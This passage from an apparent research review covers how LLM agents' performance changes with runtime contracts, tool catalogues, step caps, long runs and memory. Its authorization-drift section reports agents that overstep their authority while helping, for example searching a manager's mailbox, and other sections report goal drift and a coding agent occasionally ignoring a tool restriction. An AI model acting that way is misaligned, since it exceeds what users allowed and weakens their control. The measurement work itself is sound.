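A harness can also change what happens to an agent's work after each action. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act by writing short Python programs, which call tools and store the results in variables. A runtime contract is the rule for what happens to those variables. Under a persistent contract, the next program can use them, while under a stateless contract the software erases them after every turn but keeps progress on the task.

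In the main task, the agent sees a list of 40 to 65 items and can inspect each one to learn its weight, value and class. It then has to choose a valuable set within a weight limit. Only four of the 26 classes are allowed, and the agent finds out which by trying to take items. Its score is the value of its selection as a fraction of the best possible value.

May and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash solve the same 1,000 tasks under each contract. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the persistent demonstrations and another on the stateless ones, then tested both copies under both contracts on 25 new tasks. They also varied how many tool calls the agent could make per turn.

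| Variables in training | Variables in use | Score, 80 calls per turn | Tokens | Score, 25 calls per turn | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.77 | 37,000 | 0.66 | 113,000 |
| Kept | Erased | 0.61 | 162,000 | 0.07 | 498,000 |
| Erased | Kept | 0.23 | 128,000 | 0.12 | 288,000 |
| Erased | Erased | 0.51 | 146,000 | 0.26 | 172,000 |

When limited to 80 calls per turn, the agent trained with persistent variables still did fairly well without them, but it used 4.4 times as many tokens. When limited to 25 calls, it scored almost zero without the variables and 0.66 with them. The demonstrations it was trained on had the same 25-call cap, so the cap was not a change from training.

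The collapse comes from a loop. The agent tends to inspect the items in one long program, and its first program is typically written to make about 40 calls, whether the cap stated in the prompt is 25 or 80. Under the higher cap, the program finishes, and the agent can rebuild its table of results in a single turn after the reset erases it. Under the lower cap, the software stops the program partway through and the reset erases the partial table. The agent lists the items again, starts inspecting from the beginning, and reaches the cap again before it gets to anything new.

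On average, this agent made 681 inspections per task but saw only 25.7 different items, so 96% of its inspections were repeats. It ran out of turns on 23 of the 25 tasks. On 84% of the turns that followed an interruption, it went back to the list before inspecting anything new, which it never did when variables persisted. Allowing four times as many turns did not raise the score.

May and colleagues found the same pattern in a second run and after retraining with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all four cases, tightening the cap widened the gap between persistent and stateless deployment by 0.40 to 0.55.

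Two other tasks show that the loop matters only under certain conditions. When the agent had to work out a hidden numerical rule, it wrote short programs of at most 19 calls and never reached either cap. Losing its variables still lowered its score, from 0.69 to 0.41 under the higher cap and from 0.70 to 0.33 under the lower one, so erasing work can hurt performance even when the agent is never interrupted. In a navigation task, the researchers restricted a mapping tool so that the agent often hit the cap. The agent then kept restarting even when its variables survived, and it did badly under both contracts. The loop therefore explains a difference between contracts only when the agent would have continued if its work had survived.

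The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of erasing variables, because each contract came with its own instructions and examples. The stateless demonstrations were also about 2.3 times as long, and at least 117 of the 1,000 were cut short to fit, which may have weakened the agent trained on them. Under the stateless contract with 80 calls per turn, that agent scored 0.51 and the agent trained with persistent variables scored 0.61, although the difference is within the noise. An agent can perform much worse after a runtime change and still be the best one available for the new runtime.

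### Renamed and regrouped tools

Software companies often rename or reorganise their tools without changing what the tools can do. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested such changes in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as washing a knife and putting it in a drawer. The original version had 13 tools with short names. The renamed version changed "Go" to "NavigateTo", for example. The regrouped version merged the 13 tools into five, so moving to a drawer meant calling "ReceptacleControl" and setting its action to "navigate_to". The set of possible operations stayed the same in every version, whereas real tool catalogues also grow.

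Kim and colleagues trained the models with the original tools and described the new tools in the prompt at test time. They also tested the untrained models with each set of tools, which makes it possible to calculate a retention ratio. These are the success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in a sparse harness, which gave each tool only a one-line description.

| | Original | Renamed | Regrouped |
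|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Trained | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Trained gain | 48.2 | 46.4 | −10.8 |
| Retention ratio | | 0.96 | −0.22 |

Renaming the tools barely affected the trained model's performance, but regrouping them made it perform worse than the untrained model. The untrained model did better with the regrouped tools than with the originals, so regrouping hadn't made them harder to use in general. Training had apparently made the model's skill depend on a particular form of call. The 3-billion-parameter version was more fragile, and renaming alone reduced its gain from training from 54.7 points to 12.5.

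The researchers also trained models in two more informative harnesses. The middle one listed the tools available at each moment, and the rich one added detailed tool descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. They conclude that training with more information generally makes agents more robust to changes in the tools. The trained models' scores mostly support this, but the retention ratios are less consistent. After regrouping, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO kept 62% of its gain in the middle harness and 35% in the rich one. With GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives credit for individual steps, it kept 27%, 17% and 58% in the sparse, middle and rich harnesses. The agents still had the extra information during these tests, so we can't tell from the results how they would have performed without it.

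In another experiment, Kim and colleagues did vary the information between training and testing. They trained agents in the sparse harness and added a richer one afterwards, but they did not train agents in a rich harness and then remove it.

The 7-billion-parameter GRPO agent trained in the sparse harness scored 55.6% without the rich harness and 55.4% when given it after training. An agent trained in the rich harness from the start scored 77.9%. The untrained model gained 21.6 points from the same information, so training in the sparse harness had left the model much less able to benefit from it. The HarnessAdapt-RL control also benefited less from tools it hadn't trained with.

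A 3-billion-parameter GiGPO agent scored 67.6% when it first received the rich harness. Retraining it with a fifth of the original training budget raised its score to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for an agent that had used the harness throughout. These results don't show whether an agent trained with rich information could do without it. An agent that fails to use new advice might still perform well without advice it has already learned.

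### Habits of turn-taking

Training can also affect how much an agent tries to do before waiting for a reply. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indian languages. Both versions started from the same checkpoint and were trained on mathematics, structured outputs, multiple-choice questions and office tasks with tools. The second was also trained to follow instructions in Indian languages, with a reward for answering in the right script.

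This second version usually made one tool call per message, even when a task needed several at once. On a function-calling benchmark, its accuracy on tasks that require parallel calls fell close to zero, while its accuracy on a set of multi-turn tasks rose from 34.0% at the starting checkpoint to 58.0%. It could still make the other calls. When Raj and colleagues gave it a second turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of the 96 cases they examined.

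It scored 26.9 points higher than the first version on a simulated telecoms help desk, where the agent exchanges messages with a customer, but 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, where it repairs software on its own. Raj and colleagues suggest that the habit came from a training environment that alternates between calls and replies, and that it helps in conversation but hinders an agent when it could do several things at once.

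This is plausible, but the evidence for the habit is stronger than the evidence that it affects coding. Both versions were trained on the same kind of office task, so alternating turns cannot easily explain why they differ. The second version also scored 13.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code, so it may have become worse at coding in general. The two versions differed in several other training settings, and the main comparison uses a single training run of each.

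### An order for checking failures

Superficial failures can hide deeper ones, so it makes sense to look for the most superficial problem first. If all of an agent's calls are unreadable, for example, its run won't show whether it would also repeat work or choose badly. The same checks should cover the untrained model in both harnesses and the trained agent in its old harness, since some wasted calls are normal even there.

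**Malformed calls** are calls that the harness cannot read, often because they name a tool that doesn't exist. After the ALFWorld tools were regrouped, 81.2% of calls from the GiGPO agent trained in the sparse harness were malformed. The agent invented plausible tool names such as "GoToDiningTable". If a simple program that translates old calls into the new format restores the score, the agent still has the underlying skill.

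Formatting can also inflate the original gain. The first of Raj and colleagues' models improved by about 35 points on a mathematics benchmark. The share of answers it put in the required box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers hardly changed, from 91.1% to 92.6%. By their calculation, the change in boxing accounts for 95% of the gain. They did not regrade the unboxed answers, so it is unknown how many were correct, but much of the gain could come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

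A call can have the right format and still achieve nothing, such as trying to take an object from a closed drawer. The GiGPO agent trained in the rich harness formatted 95.7% of its calls correctly after the regrouping, but the simulator could not carry out 34.9% of those. Its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. A translator would not help, because the agent has learned the new format but uses it at the wrong moments. Clearer error messages or practice with the new tools would be more promising.

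**Repeated work.** If the calls succeed but the agent makes little progress, the next step is to count how many calls produce anything new and check what the agent does after an interruption or reset. May and colleagues tried to fix this problem by preserving the agent's variables whenever the cap interrupted a program. This eliminated the errors from missing variables after interruptions, but the agent recovered only 17% of the gap between its score and that of an agent with persistent variables, and it restarted its work just as often. Telling the agent which variables had survived reduced restarts from 86% of the turns after an interruption to 31%, but its score did not improve. The rest of the prompt still described a runtime that erases everything, which may have confused the agent. Even so, an agent may need training in how to resume work, as well as access to its earlier work.

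**Wrong choices.** An agent can also have the information it needs and fail to use it. May and colleagues replayed the runs with the cap of 25 and used an exact solver to find the best selection from the items the agent had already inspected. Even the agent caught in the loop had seen enough to reach 71% of the best possible value, but it achieved only 9% of what those items allowed. With persistent variables, the figures were 83% and 80%. Most of the looping agent's loss therefore came after it had found good items, when it had to work out which classes were allowed and take the items.

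An evaluator can find out why an agent chooses badly by presenting the same situations in the old and new formats. If the agent's choice changes but the right action doesn't, the cause is readout drift, and restoring the old layout should help. If the right action changes but the agent still makes its old choice, the cause is target shift, and the agent needs practice in the new harness. If the agent made the same mistake in the old harness, the mistake is part of the training residual, and the change of runtime didn't cause it.

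This comparison requires knowing the right action, which is rarely possible in open-ended work. For coding agents, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* uses a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, as a substitute for the best policy. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B in five coding harnesses, where its success rate ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%, and compared the kinds of action the two models chose. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling put the five harnesses in the right order, which neither estimate did alone. The harness with the lowest success rate had about the same mismatch per decision as the one with the highest, but it required nearly three times as many decisions. The estimates come from only three tasks, and the top two harnesses are nearly tied, so the method is more useful for suggesting where an agent goes wrong than for predicting how well it will do.

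## Loosening limits on tools, steps and permissions

Lifting a limit gives an agent more options, which it may use well or badly, so its score can rise or fall. One view is that limits designed for weaker models hold stronger ones back. Another is that limits do part of the agent's work by narrowing its choices, ending its runs and keeping it away from things it should leave alone. If the second view is right, a score earned under limits overstates what the agent can do without them.

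None of the experiments in this section test the same model before and after training, so they can't provide a retention ratio, but they suggest when a limit is likely to matter.

### More tools to choose from

Companies often add tools to an agent that is already in use. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes an agent worse at its old tasks when its weights stay the same. Its tasks come from two existing benchmarks. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers office systems such as email, calendars and customer service, and Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of professional software.

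They ranked the tools by how many tasks require them and released them in three to six stages, starting with the most widely used. Each task enters the test at the first stage where all the tools it needs are available, and stays in from then on. Tools never change or disappear, so every task remains possible. By the last stage, an average of 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a given task. Ke and colleagues built similar sequences for skills, which are written procedures the agent can look up, and for specialist agents that carry out work for a lead agent.

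Their measure of loss, backward transfer, compares each group of tasks at the final stage with the same group when it entered:

backward transfer = Σ nᵢ × (final pass rateᵢ − first pass rateᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of tasks in group i, and the sum leaves out the last group to enter. If the pass rate falls from 50% to 40% on one group of 40 tasks and rises from 30% to 50% on another group of 10, backward transfer is (40 × −10 + 10 × 20) / 50, or −4 points.

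In their summary of results, Ke and colleagues report losses of 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. These are the worst cases of backward transfer for agents that carry nothing over from one stage to the next. The paper's opening overview instead gives "performance drops" of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, but the paper never defines them, so the first set is safer to use.

The 34.7% drop comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5 on the professional software tasks. Codex passed only about 5% of these tasks, so the drop must be relative to its earlier pass rate, not in percentage points. With about 100 test tasks, losing a third of a 5% pass rate means passing only one or two fewer tasks.

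The agents also did fairly well overall with everything available, compared with a version of the test that offered only what each task needs.

| Pass rate (%) | Only what the task needs | Everything released |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, office systems | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Tools, professional software | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| Skills, office systems | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Skills, professional software | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Specialist agents, office systems | 6.5 | 8.8 |
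| Specialist agents, professional software | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and the agent used 2.8 times as many tokens to achieve it. This gain is compatible with negative backward transfer because the two comparisons use different baselines. The table compares the full catalogue with the minimum set of tools for each task, whereas backward transfer compares it with the smaller catalogue available when the task was introduced. Some extra tools seem to help, perhaps by providing another way to do the job, but adding more can make the agent fail tasks it used to pass.

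Ke and colleagues looked at how the lead agent's delegation to specialist agents had changed on office tasks. Its choice of specialists had changed by 25% on tasks it no longer passed, compared with 13% on tasks it still passed. The lead agent more often stopped calling a specialist it had previously used with success than got distracted by a new one.

Some of the agents adapted between stages by storing memories, rewriting their instructions or changing their own code. On office tasks with a growing set of tools, an agent that stored short reflections on earlier tasks passed 38.6%, compared with 30.2% without adaptation. It did worse on professional software, where it passed 10.1%, compared with 12.2% without adaptation. Two other methods helped agents retain their ability to do old tasks, but on professional software, adapting to a new stage made them worse at that stage's tasks, by 28.5%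 and 11.1%.

Limiting the agent's tools during adaptation did not hurt its performance once the limit was removed. The agent that stored reflections could see only the tools each practice task needed, and it then passed 39.1% of test tasks with the full catalogue. Adaptation took 17.9 hours instead of 23.9. The game-playing agents that trained behind an action mask did get worse without it, but this agent had been adding to its memory rather than changing its weights.

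Tools from unrelated fields caused larger losses. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the tools for search, coding, reasoning and service tasks at once, instead of only those for the task at hand. Every model's average score fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7.0%, and GPT-5's fell by 22.7%, from 60.9 to 47.1.

The exceptions were mostly in search. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.2 to 23.1. Li and colleagues found that agents were using tools meant for other fields. In one case, an agent looking for a particular language model queried a model library directly and got details that were hard to find through a web search. The office agents may have coped better with a large catalogue for the same reason, since most of their extra tools worked on the same systems as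 the task.

### Restricting a coding agent to one tool

If having many tools can burden an agent, having very few might be enough. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested this with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. They compared each agent's usual tools with two restricted sets. One had a command line and tools for reading files but not for editing them. The other had a single tool that runs Python and command-line code. Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs, three times with each set of tools.

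The choice of tools made little difference to success. In every case, the one-tool version's pass rate was within three percentage points of the cheapest alternative's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The table compares their costs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | −24.6% | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Software repair | +14.4% (not significant) | −19.9% |

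Codex saved money on repairs by combining several operations in one script. It made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, with almost the same number of calls to the model. It also used its scripts to trim long outputs before reading them. Claude Code did not combine operations, and without an editing tool it had to write a script for every change to a file, so it produced 40% more output. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that at least one version usually failed. On repairs that all three versions usually solved, the cost difference shrank to 4.1%.

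These results don't fit either view especially well. All three versions could run code, so the restriction made the work less convenient but no less possible, and it affected cost more than the outcome. Removing tools alone did not guarantee savings, since the version of Codex without editing tools was the most expensive on repairs.

A weaker model may depend more on specialised tools. The one trained with HarnessAdapt-RL did, although it had also trained with the tools it lost. The restriction on Codex also relied partly on Codex obeying it, since Yang and colleagues could only tell it in the prompt not to use its editing tool. By their count, it broke this rule in fewer than 1% of cases.

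*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found much larger differences in token use between whole harnesses. On one software task, Codex used 5.6 times as many tokens as a simpler harness called pi, and Claude Code used 28 times as many. The Codex figure comes from only four completed runs and the Claude Code figure from only two, with different mixes of models, and the study could not identify which harness feature caused the differences.

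### More steps and more time

Raising a cap on steps helps most when the old cap made success impossible. *Gym-Anything* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on long tasks that involve operating ordinary software through its screen. The model passed 2.0% of the tasks with a cap of 50 steps, 2.5% with 100, 6.5% with 200 and 11.5% with 2,000. The rate rose mostly above 100 steps, probably because most of the tasks need more than that. When a second agent reviewed the work and pointed out missing parts, the pass rate rose further to 14.0% under the same 2,000-step cap.

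That reviewer probably helped because agents often stop before they have to. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied runs on two benchmarks where agents can submit work repeatedly and keep their best score. AutoLab has research engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE has software tasks with a 20-hour cap. On AutoLab, agents chose to stop in 66% of runs, typically about a third of the way through the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended early, typically about halfway through. A longer deadline would have made no difference to these runs.

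The agents may still have had useful work to do when they stopped. They tended to stop just after making a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. Zheng and colleagues compared these runs with others by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment but continued. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

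Those runs might have continued because they were going well, so the comparison doesn't prove that the others would have gained as much. However, Zheng and colleagues also calculated from the recorded runs that having the harness start a fresh attempt whenever an agent quit would have added 4.4 and 3.5 points within the original budget.

Runs that were behind gained the most from more time. When two runs by the same model on the same task were 10 points apart, the lower one gained 2.4 points more than the other over the next tenth of the budget on AutoLab, and 3.0 points more on FrontierSWE. A long stretch without progress made an improvement less likely soon, but it did not make the next improvement smaller. A harness that stops every stalled run will therefore cut off some that could still improve a lot.

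How early an agent stops can also distort the measured gain from training. The two models that stopped earliest on AutoLab gained the least per hour of budget but the most per hour worked. Training that teaches an agent to finish quickly may therefore look less effective under a long budget.

Li and colleagues went further and told agents to keep working whenever they tried to finish, until their accumulated history reached a set length. As that length increased, accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though for some models and tasks it fell from the start. Individual answers also switched between right and wrong. Some of this switching was due to chance, because each length was tested in a new run, but Li and colleagues also found that a long history interfered with reasoning that had been correct earlier.

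The two studies probably differ because in only one of them could an agent replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the other, AutoLab and FrontierSWE keep the best submission, so further work cannot lower the score. Zheng and colleagues calculate that counting the last submission instead would lower it by about 8 points.

Some invented numbers show how this can produce both a rise and a fall. Suppose each extra round of work corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Accuracy stops changing when

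10% × (1 − accuracy) = 5% × accuracy

which happens at 67%. An agent that starts at 50% will improve with more rounds, while one that starts at 80% will get worse. If a reliable check always keeps the right answer, the 5% loss disappears and accuracy can only rise.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem when agents made several separate attempts. More attempts raised the chance that at least one was right, but the agents were poor at identifying which one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that longer reasoning can help a small model beat a larger one on hard problems, but the benefit depends on the task and on the method for searching and checking answers.

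A larger budget can therefore help an agent only because another constraint, such as an automatic score, is still in place. An evaluator who lifts the step cap and also removes the scoring could see performance fall when lifting the cap alone would have raised it.

### Permissions that nothing enforces

An agent can complete its task and still exceed its authority. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do this while trying to help, without any attacker misleading them. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might also search a manager's mailbox. What they call authorization drift includes reading data the task doesn't need, using tools for unauthorised purposes, affecting people or systems outside the task, and continuing to act after the task should have ended.

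The benchmark has 648 tasks in simulated workplaces and services. Each is designed to offer an acceptable way to finish and several tempting but unnecessary actions that the software does not block. A run counts as drifting if it includes any action on a list of violations, so the benchmark can miss kinds of overreach that its designers did not expect. A separate model, which does not see the violations, judges whether the agent completed the task.

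A human reviewer checked 20 of the benchmark's tasks and found no explicit prohibitions in their instructions. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent respects limits that a sensible professional would infer. Agents might drift less often if the instructions stated those limits.

These are the results for some of the 13 models, working with only a basic harness.

| % of runs | Completed | Drifted | Completed without drift |
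|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5 | 60.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 |

Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke drift, so these rates are less alarming than they would be in ordinary use. They ran two of the tested models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, on each draft task and revised it if too few runs drifted. Each of these models had the highest drift rate in its family, which may be partly due to this process.

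Drift was also persistent: when each model attempted the tasks four times, its overall drift rate varied by less than two percentage points between rounds. For the three models that drifted in more than half of their runs, a task that provoked drift once did so in about 83–86% of attempts. An evaluator can therefore find much of this behaviour by running each task once, but if a model drifts on a task and then doesn't on a retry, the improvement would usually be due to chance.

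Models that completed more tasks tended to drift more, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 13 models. This is partly because a model that does very little has few chances to overstep. Llama-4-Maverick rarely drifted, but it also failed nearly three quarters of the tasks.

Capable agents don't have to drift to succeed, though. Cao and colleagues found at least one successful run without drift for 86% of the tasks they analysed, and only about 5% were completed only in runs with drift. Six models completed between 90% and 93% of runs, yet their drift rates ranged from 43% to 61%. Model size did not explain the difference either, as the largest Qwen model drifted less than the smallest. Human reviewers found a problem with the acceptable route in six of the 20 tasks they checked, so a few tasks may have been harder to complete properly than their designers intended.

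The choice of score matters a great deal when measuring a trained gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completes almost 10 percentage points more runs than Ministral-3-14B, but Ministral completes almost 23 points more without drift. Training could likewise raise a single model's success rate while reducing the amount of work it does within its authority.

Changing the harness did not reliably solve the problem. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a harness that makes a plan and then carries it out cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but also cut its completion rate from 93% to 24%. A lighter harness that alternates between reasoning and acting worked better for this model, lowering its drift rate to 30%. The share of runs it completed without drift, calculated from the reported rates, rose from 37% to about 46%, but that share fell for the other three models tested this way.

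This is strong evidence that limits matter to an agent's performance, if performance includes staying within its authority, but much weaker evidence that permissions help agents complete tasks. Most of the tasks have an acceptable route, so software that blocked the unauthorised actions might only slightly reduce the number of tasks completed. Cao and colleagues did not test this, and an agent whose action is blocked could take the acceptable route, keep trying the same action or give up.

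## Measuring performance over long unattended runs

An agent that works well for 50 steps may work badly after 5,000, even if nobody changes its weights, tools or permissions. Its history grows, software summarises the older parts, and early mistakes stay in its files and notes. Most benchmarks end too soon to detect any such decline. Common agent tests such as SWE-bench Pro and BrowseComp last 175 turns or fewer, according to a conference slide by the evaluation company Andon Labs (AI Engineer, 2026).

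Long tasks are usually harder than short ones in ways other than duration, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of duration, even with the weights and harness fixed. If an agent completes 80% of ten-minute jobs and 30% of ten-hour jobs, the lower rate may be because the longer jobs require knowledge it lacks. A better test is to give the agent the same small task at step 20 and step 2,000 of a run.

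### Compounding error

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and with 99.9% accuracy, about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the horizon, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

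H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, this horizon grows to about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show this tenfold improvement as a gain of less than one percentage point.

Compounding also makes the retention ratio hard to interpret over time. In an invented example, training raises accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5%, and neither the original model nor the trained one becomes less accurate during the run.

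| Steps | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 60.6 | 24.0 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The retention ratio between 100 and 500 steps is 0.31, although the agent has lost none of its skill. The horizon is a better measure here because training doubles it, from 69 to 138 steps.

Real agents often violate the formula's assumptions. A coding agent can run its tests, find a mistake and fix it. If it goes off track on 1% of steps but has a 20% chance of recovering at each later step, it will be on track about 95% of the time, however long it runs. Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. It averages 99% accuracy per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula gives. But if one error makes the next more likely,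 accuracy on the first few steps will overstate how well the agent does later. Short tests therefore can't reliably predict how an agent will perform in a long run.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test whether accuracy per step stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires almost no thought. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets a word and must look up the number and add it to a running total. Because the task supplies both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), the model can go wrong only in execution.

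The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the run. Errors carried over from earlier totals cannot explain this drop, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

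The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is plausibly because language models learn to continue patterns in their input, so a list of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

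Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it cannot shorten an unbroken run of correct answers. It matters most in work where an agent can make some mistakes and still succeed. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and a simulated shopping site.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the harness deletes earlier reasoning from the history, which leaves the models less to imitate. If so, the protection comes partly from the harness, and a different one could remove it. Deleting old history also helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

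Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably complete even four look-ups and additions, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, completed over 100. This looks like a trained gain that grows with the length of the task, although some of it comes from letting R1 write out its work. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. These are all 2025 models, so the numbers no longer show the limits of what agents can do.

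### Drifting from a goal or a manner

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still stop pursuing the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested for this by stating a goal in each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its input, and then exposing the agent to situations that favoured a competing goal. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns in the text as the context lengthened. This fits well with self-conditioning but doesn't show that self-conditioning caused the drift, and the models are now several generations old.

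*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder change, which it calls persona drift, in newer models and over much longer histories. For example, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but pick Python after a long coding session.

Their method can also measure other kinds of drift. They copy a session at a chosen point, put an unrelated question to the copy and then discard it, so the question cannot affect the rest of the session. As a control, they ask the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it keeps to the usual assistant manner, and the drift is the filler score minus the real-session score.

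Seventeen of 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points on one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly drifted.

Across 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then declined slightly. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drift seems to come from having real work in the context rather than from gradual deterioration. An evaluator who tested only a fresh chat and the end of a session could easily have concluded that the drift built up gradually.

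The size of the effect is uncertain. Ding and colleagues used five models as judges, and the models' judgments differed even on the effect's average direction across the 57 sessions. The main comparison also gave all 23 models a transcript produced by Claude, so it doesn't show how each model would drift over its own work. A user sent about one message for every eight agent steps, so the sessions were not unattended.

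A long history can also improve an agent's work. Ding and colleagues had three models produce the next tool call at 25 points in real coding sessions, either after the session's own history or after an equally long history from an unrelated task. All three filled in the details of the call more accurately with the session's own history. The benefit nearly vanished when the next call belonged to a different task, so the researchers attribute it to the file paths and error messages still in the context, not to drift. When they counted missing or unreadable calls as failures, however, the improvement remained statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6.

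### What memory loses

When a history becomes too long for the model to read at once, the agent has to rely on some kind of memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how this memory fails over 50 to 200 sessions while the model's weights stay frozen. In the main experiments, agents went through 50 conversation sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens. They answered fixed questions at ten checkpoints, and a program marked the answers. The questions did not change the agents' memory.

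Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of ageing in agents. Compression failures occur when the memory no longer contains a fact, and interference failures occur when the fact is still there but similar entries crowd it out. Revision failures occur when a fact has changed and the agent gives the old version. Maintenance failures follow an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its memory.

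The table gives the first three kinds of loss for agents using the model gpt-6-luna.

| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Fall in accuracy on stored facts | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Search over extracted items (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
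| Memory that the model repeatedly consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Keeping everything preserves every fact but makes the right one harder to find, especially when old and new versions are stored together. Repeated consolidation keeps the latest values but loses nearly all the facts that never changed.

A stronger model improves only the steps that the model itself performs. When the models managed their own notes, the older GPT-4o-mini lost 76% of facts, compared with 9% for gpt-6-luna. When they only read the results of a search over the raw history, interference lowered performance by 37 points with both models.

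These failures are hard to notice in use. As similar entries piled up, GPT-4o-mini rarely answered that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The prompt asked only for a value, which probably made that answer less likely. Accuracy was lower still when the agent needed a fact for a task, such as drafting an email to "my gym", than when the question named the fact directly. Testing with direct questions therefore tends to overestimate how well an agent will recall facts during tasks.

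To find the cause of a wrong answer, Zhu and colleagues ask the question again with a perfect search of the agent's memory, and then with the original passages from the history. If the perfect search fixes the answer, the agent's own search caused the error. If only the original passages fix it, the memory did not preserve the information in a usable form. If neither does, the model cannot use the information even when given it.

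### Instructions that disappear in a summary

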